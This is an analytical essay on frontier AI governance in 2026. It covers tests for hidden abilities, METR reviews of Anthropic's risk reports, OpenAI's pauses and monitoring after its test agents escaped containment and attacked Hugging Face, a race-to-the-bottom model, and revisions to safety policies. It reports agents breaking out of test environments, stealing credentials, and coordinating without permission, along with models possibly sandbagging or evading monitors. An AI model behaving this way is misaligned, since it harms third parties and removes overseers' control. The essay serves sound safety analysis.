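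Anthropic checked whether Opus 4.6 was hiding abilities by having a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability tests. This check relies on Opus 4.6's visible reasoning. Anthropic thinks a model that deliberately underperformed would probably mention it there at least some of the time. Mowshowitz accepts that this may be true today but expects it to stop being true when it matters most.

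OpenAI's tests of Astra are hard to interpret for the same reason. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set traps that gave models a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to break in in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra never tried. This result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap would have got the same score.

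A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each time, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which happened in January 2026 and which Anthropic discovered only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about other possible cases, but the January case couldn't inform decisions made in the seven months before it was discovered.

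### Thresholds that need judgement

Even a good test may leave a company unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. But Anthropic said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". So it published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

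METR, an outside evaluator, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

Better access did not remove the uncertainty. Four METR researchers later spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their main figures. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the current acceleration.

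The estimate of 1.9 is just below the doubling in speed in Anthropic's research threshold, and the interval extends well above and below that level. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison and how well benchmarks represent progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

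METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But METR published its review in November, almost four months after the date it covers.

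Most readers can't judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could help other companies speed up. That is a reasonable concern about publishing the evidence, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a government regulator.

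Using perplexity to set shared thresholds, as OpenAI proposes, would replace some judgement with a number. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code.

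### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

A company's models can also do harm before the company has decided whether to release them. In October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warned that rapid progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development. The clearest example comes from OpenAI, where staff had several chances to act before the Hugging Face attack.

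The first was in May. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with one another, which they were not supposed to be able to do. The team didn't understand how significant this was.

On 27 June, staff let a suspicious evaluation continue. After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then left their test environment again and attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. About 1,200 agents had been in contact and around 700 took part in the attack, copying private code and stealing credentials. OpenAI did not realise its own models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

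The May decision is the easiest to excuse, since the messages may have looked like a curiosity. Resuming the tests in July is much harder to defend. By then OpenAI had evidence of suspicious behaviour as well as a crashed server, and repairing the server did not address the agents' tendency to get around restrictions.

OpenAI had also misjudged which work was dangerous. It says it had focused its monitoring on models its employees used and on large reinforcement learning runs because it considered those the riskiest.

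Yet the unmonitored evaluations behind the attack combined strong hacking ability with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company reduced the safeguards to test the models' abilities fully, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Testing this way makes sense because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. But a company then needs strong containment before it knows how strong a dangerous ability is.

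### Astra and the pauses

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. By then it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each piece of this work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring.

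The next major decision concerned Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that researchers would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Some Astra training continued because it already met the requirements.

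On 18 August, OpenAI described its new monitoring system. Automated detectors examine a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything worrying to more powerful systems, which study the model's reasoning and actions. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is substantial but not prohibitive, given that OpenAI believes its models might otherwise attack someone.

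OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached Critical, and it released the model two days later.

The new protections soon failed in at least one place. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access despite the measures meant to prevent it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, a much stronger reaction than in June, when staff let a suspicious evaluation continue.

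Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Here testing did what a framework needs, because it led the company to hold back a finished model.

In November, OpenAI described a three-stage process that requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move toward public release. During research, OpenAI also tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape.

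OpenAI can now stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. Someone still has to give that order, which is more likely now that OpenAI requires staff to pause an activity if they can't quickly dismiss a top-priority alert. In June, staff could continue unless they had a reason to stop.

### Whether OpenAI's framework failed

Critics have a strong case that the framework failed. OpenAI had put off specifying safeguards for Critical models and had not done so when Astra reached that level. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI therefore improvised its protections, and that a framework revised in response to a serious incident is not serving its purpose.

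The Hugging Face attack also involved models below Critical, the framework's strictest level. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the requirement for full safeguards during development had never applied to the models that carried out the attack. A better definition of Critical might not have helped, since the attack resulted from a combination of hacking ability, misaligned behaviour and weak containment.

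Others see the events of August as evidence that the framework worked. OpenAI restricted work on Astra as soon as it could no longer rule out Critical ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* presents the slowdown as a real effect of the framework, but doubts whether the effect will last under commercial pressure.

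This reading is right about the restrictions on Astra but overstates the framework's role in the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote in September that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to strengthen its training infrastructure. The 11-day stop also followed an incident, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment tests, which version 2 covers in little detail. Of these four decisions, only the restrictions on Astra clearly came from a capability threshold.

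It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI fully obeyed its own rule to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. The framework contained no standard for checking the safeguards, and OpenAI decided for itself that they were sufficient. The company could say that it specified them in its August announcements and stopped any work that fell short.

The most plausible conclusion is that the framework failed to prevent the attack but gave OpenAI a useful rule once the company was alarmed. OpenAI might have responded less forcefully to the Astra result if the attack hadn't happened, but the framework also left it less freedom to treat that result as just another impressive score.

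Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By then, however, it had already disclosed three incidents of its own and was about to report a fourth. These were less serious than the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic attributed the internet access to a configuration error, but its models had still entered other people's systems.

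### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to catch dangers that no single threshold covers. In August 2026, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then assessed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had the internal version of the report but not the deeper access that Anthropic has since promised to embedded evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

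Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limits on ability disappear as models improve, whereas good safeguards might continue to work. METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that the main reason for reassurance could disappear quickly.

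Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers therefore agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but did not trust the method used to reach it. That is tolerable while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. It would be dangerous later, because the method could produce the same conclusion after the risk had risen.

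### Thresholds, safety cases and risk estimates

The events of 2026 have pushed companies away from relying on thresholds alone. OpenAI is moving toward safety cases for its training runs, and Anthropic already estimates the overall risk from its models. Each gives a company a different basis for a decision:

| Basis | Question for the company | Usual result if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
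| Capability threshold | Can this model do a particular dangerous thing? | Depends on the rule; both Anthropic with Opus 4 and OpenAI with Astra added protection |
| Safety case | Why is this run or release safe enough? | The work waits until the argument is good enough |
| Overall risk estimate | How much risk do all our models create, and do the benefits justify it? | The company can proceed if it explains why |

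A threshold is the easiest of these to use quickly, because staff can agree in advance on what a result will trigger and can act before settling every argument about the model. But a threshold for hacking ability doesn't measure whether the model would use that ability or whether the test environment can contain the model.

A safety case can combine all of this. With one, OpenAI would have had to explain, before resuming its tests on 7 July, why the agents could not leave again and how staff would find out if they did. Reporting that it had repaired the server would not have been enough. But a determined team can argue persuasively for almost anything, so the result depends on who judges the case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level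 of capability.

An overall risk estimate can include models that a company never plans to release and dangers that arise from several systems together. In its June 2026 progress report, METR found periodic assessments of a whole company a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than assessments of a single model at release. METR had tried this approach in a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

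However, a low estimate can depend heavily on the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if there is also a 2% chance that the model is deceptive enough to defeat all three at once, the total rises to about 2.1%, or 21 times as much. These numbers are invented, but the layers of Anthropic's argument about misalignment share this kind of weakness.

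Estimates also go out of date. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, about three months after that cutoff. If Anthropic was by then improving its models twice as fast as before, those three months brought roughly as much progress as six months had earlier. An annual or even quarterly estimate is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to continue a training run today. To make that decision, a company needs an alarm that works during the run and a rule that staff will stop the run when they can't explain the alarm.

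## Does restraint survive competition?

Stopping a training run delays a company, and its rivals can use that time to catch up. How cautious a company can be therefore depends partly on how far ahead it is and how much it would mind losing.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

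A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader then chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. The reasoning takes four steps:

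1. If the leader chooses *s*, the follower can win only by setting its own safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. Winning this way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds times the value of a rival's success.
4. The follower holds back as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

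The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake, so it goes right up to that limit.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.4 instead, the leader chooses 0.5, and the risk is 50%. The follower could then win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, but it gains nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6). If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win at just under 0.4, which is worth more than the 0.36 it would get from losing, so the less careful team would win.

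A leader in this position takes a risk it dislikes because a rival would otherwise take a bigger one. Anthropic gave much the same reason in 2026 for dropping its promise to pause.

### More teams and more information

The paper also covers cases in which teams know only their own capability, or not even that. Its formulas give the following risks of disaster when *e* = 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2:

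| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous here mainly because they shrink the average gap between the best two teams, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make teams take more risks. A team that doesn't know where it stands might win without cutting corners, so cutting them could spoil its victory. But a leader that sees a rival close behind knows it has to cut corners to stay ahead. If teams barely mind losing and skill counts for little, however, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each team to know only its own.

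This is a mild warning about OpenAI's decision to publish its progress on perplexity, which shows rivals how capable its models are. But the teams in the model never learn how careful their rivals are, which embedded evaluators could reveal. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could escape the race by building trust, merging or agreeing on common aims, and note that secrecy makes such agreements harder.

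Real competition differs from the paper's model in other ways. The model leaves out races that unfold over time and teams that dislike some rivals more than others. It also assumes that nothing goes wrong until a team wins, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. An accident like that brings lawsuits and lost trust, which gives a company a selfish reason to be careful. Some safety work also makes an AI system more useful, so caution doesn't always slow a company down.

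The model also leaves out misjudgment of risk, which makes it too optimistic. Its teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are, but a real company that underestimated the danger would take fewer precautions than the formula predicts. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model is useful for showing that a small lead and a strong fear of losing can make even a well-meaning leader reckless.

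### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest real case. The 2023 version committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

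Version 2.2 also let Anthropic use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance if it could not meet its ASL-3 standard in time. If those were not possible, it would withdraw the model or, for a security failure, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

Anthropic's policy had an escape clause, which had become broader over time. GovAI explains that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add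 little to the risk. It would still have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise. Anthropic described a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. It conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

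The other reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing this penalty should make it easier for the company to be honest about risk, but it also means that admitting high risk no longer leads automatically to a pause.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped METR develop the original idea for such policies. He wanted them to push companies into building safeguards, give lawmakers tested practices to copy, and create more agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals.

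Karnofsky thinks the policy served its first purpose well when a target was ambitious but achievable. Making Claude resistant to jailbreaks required cooperation from teams across the company that had other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the policy. But the old policy also implied that Anthropic would need to protect its weights from state-backed hackers once its models reached certain thresholds, and its leaders thought the models had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such strong security in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much.

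Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anybody. More than nine months after applying its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, and even after a well-resourced controlled trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at the first sign of doubt would have had little to show a sceptical government. Karnofsky expects it would have looked alarmist while rivals found it easier to raise money and hire.

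He also rejects the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In his view, the company winning a race can most credibly propose a draw.

Karnofsky makes a good case that the old promise was badly designed. But a company that benefits from continuing is poorly placed to judge that a pause would achieve nothing. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the related objection that commitments exist so that people can rely on them when conditions are unfavourable. Anthropic gave up the promise because keeping it looked likely to put the company at a disadvantage, the situation in which outsiders most needed it.

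### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but argues that people had relied on them and will now find it harder to trust any AI company's word.

Employees' past statements are part of the evidence. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the text. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

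Hubinger answers that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them. He had also argued that such policies would work mainly by becoming regulation, and he now considers such regulation extremely unlikely.

Anthropic could always amend the policy with its board's approval, so changing it did not break the policy's rules. But the company had benefited from the impression that the promise was firmer than that. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, told critics that the policy had played some role in recruiting people worried about safety. He said that many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad in 2023 and 2024 than they turned out to be, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism".

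The escape clause is only a partial defence. Under the previous version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only once another developer had reached a dangerous threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can now lower them even if it would be the first to reach such a threshold.

Even Habryka doesn't think Anthropic should have paused just to honour its original policy. He calls that policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold Anthropic accountable for having made the promise. That seems fair, because if breaking a commitment has no consequences, the next one won't restrain anyone.

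Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who reviewed the new version for GovAI, were rather negative about it at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending or staffing for its safety goals.

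However, Anthropic did not lower any existing protections, and it began publishing assessments of overall risk that cover some internal models. Williams and Freund conclude that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would not follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought less was lost than many other critics did.

One of their criticisms has since lost some force. They argued in early 2026 that if the problem was collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that would bind everyone. Amodei proposed such legislation in November.

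### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which came ten months before Anthropic's change, allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision.

The full provision is stricter than the single line that Fortune quoted. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has done this. It can then adjust its safeguards only if it meets three conditions:

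- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition prevents one kind of race to the bottom. If two companies both had to stay above each other's level of protection, they could not take turns undercutting each other. But the clause still ties OpenAI to the least careful developer. If OpenAI's protection were 8 on a ten-point scale and a reckless rival's were 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still satisfy the third condition. Only the first condition could prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

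Competition can also affect release decisions less visibly. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements or announcing anything.

The clause remains in the latest published version, but in August 2026 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document.

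### When the marginal-risk argument works

Both companies' provisions rest on the marginal-risk argument, which Google DeepMind also uses when it judges its security. The argument is sound in some cases. Suppose anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of software flaw. If a company blocks the same ability in its own model, attackers will use the downloadable one, and the block will mostly inconvenience people trying to fix the flaws.

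This argument works only if the other model is about as capable and available to the same attackers, and if the company is right that its own decision won't change what other developers do. It becomes much weaker when several developers use it at once.

Suppose five companies have equally capable models without good safeguards, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will use one to cause a catastrophe. If only one company adds safeguards, an attacker will switch to another model and the risk will stay at 10%. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own marginal risk is zero, even though together they are responsible for the whole 10%. An agreement or a law that made all five add safeguards could remove this risk.

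The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for misalignment. An attacker who can't use one model may switch to another, but a model that escapes human control is an additional danger, whatever other companies have built. Suppose each of five models has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). Removing one model cuts it to 7.8%, so that model's marginal risk is 1.8 percentage points, almost its full 2%. A company worried mainly about losing control therefore has little excuse to take risks just because its rivals do.

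A developer can also raise the risk from other companies' models. In the race model with *e* = 0.4, a leader with a lead of 0.4 can maintain complete safety. If the follower narrows the gap to 0.2, the leader's risk of disaster rises to 50%. The follower still loses and never causes a disaster itself, so a calculation that took the leader's behaviour as given would attribute no added risk to the follower. Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but other developers may be taking some of those risks in response to Anthropic.

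The leading company has the weakest case for arguing that restraint achieves little because rivals already offer the same capabilities, since nobody else yet offers what its newest model can do. It can only predict that a rival soon will, and that prediction is easy to exaggerate.

Anthropic has set some limits on its use of the argument. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, and the company must explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements at least make the reasoning visible, though nobody outside Anthropic's own governance has to agree with it.

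### What the pauses cost

Karnofsky did not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Six months later, OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face attack and restricted work on Astra, partly because of a threshold in its framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI said the stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

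OpenAI slowed down without any guarantee that others would follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Anthropic later delayed a pretraining run by at least six weeks, although it was no longer bound by any promise.

Mowshowitz had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. A six-week pause on one run probably falls short of that. Still, these decisions are good evidence that some restraint is possible despite competition. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept a long delay, since both companies had just had security incidents of their own and OpenAI still released Astra in early September.

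### How much room the leaders have

The United States seems to lead China by months. Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty to stop development, estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. But David Sacks said the leading American companies believed their lead was growing.

Outsiders can't measure the lead precisely, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may have some too. For a cautious comparison with the delays that companies have accepted or proposed, suppose the lead is only three months, half of what Scher and colleagues estimated:

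| Delay | Length | Compared with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stop after a model gained internet access in September | 11 days | 12% |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 16% |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least 6 weeks | At least 47% |
| The extra time Amodei would like | 1 to 2 years | 4 to 8 times the lead |

The percentages for the first three overstate what the companies gave up, because other research continued. The Lifland group estimates that a delay to pretraining like Anthropic's sets progress back by only days. An American company with a lead of only three months could therefore make pauses of this kind and still be ahead of its Chinese rivals when it resumed, but it could not expect to stay ahead if it alone paused for a year.

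The two American leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, are usually each other's nearest rivals, however. Anthropic could be several months ahead of every Chinese company and still feel unable to stop for a month if OpenAI kept going. If antitrust law allowed it, an agreement between the two would let both slow down, using some of their shared lead over everyone else. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's version of this argument, which is that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, whereas under common rules each lab would know what its rivals had to do.

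Under its current policy, Anthropic's caution depends on its lead, much as the race model would predict. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. OpenAI is so close that Anthropic may never have to keep this promise.

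Under a separate commitment, if every competitor with such a model can make that strong case, Anthropic would match their level of protection and delay its own work until it did. This commitment is more promising when the leaders are close together, but Anthropic would need good evidence about safeguards inside other companies. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that evidence.

The short lead also weakens safeguards against misuse. If open models were three months behind, an ability that a company restricted in December could be available in a freely downloadable model by March. Defenders can use those months to fix software or screen orders for dangerous materials, but after that the restriction will achieve much less. Companies can keep a dangerous ability scarce for longer only if the followers also slow down or choose not to release their weights.

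Governments could lengthen the lead by restricting chips, as Amodei wants, and companies can protect it by securing their model weights. A thief who copied the leading model would erase months of advantage at once. The stronger security that Anthropic no longer promises to achieve alone would therefore also make it easier for the company to slow down.
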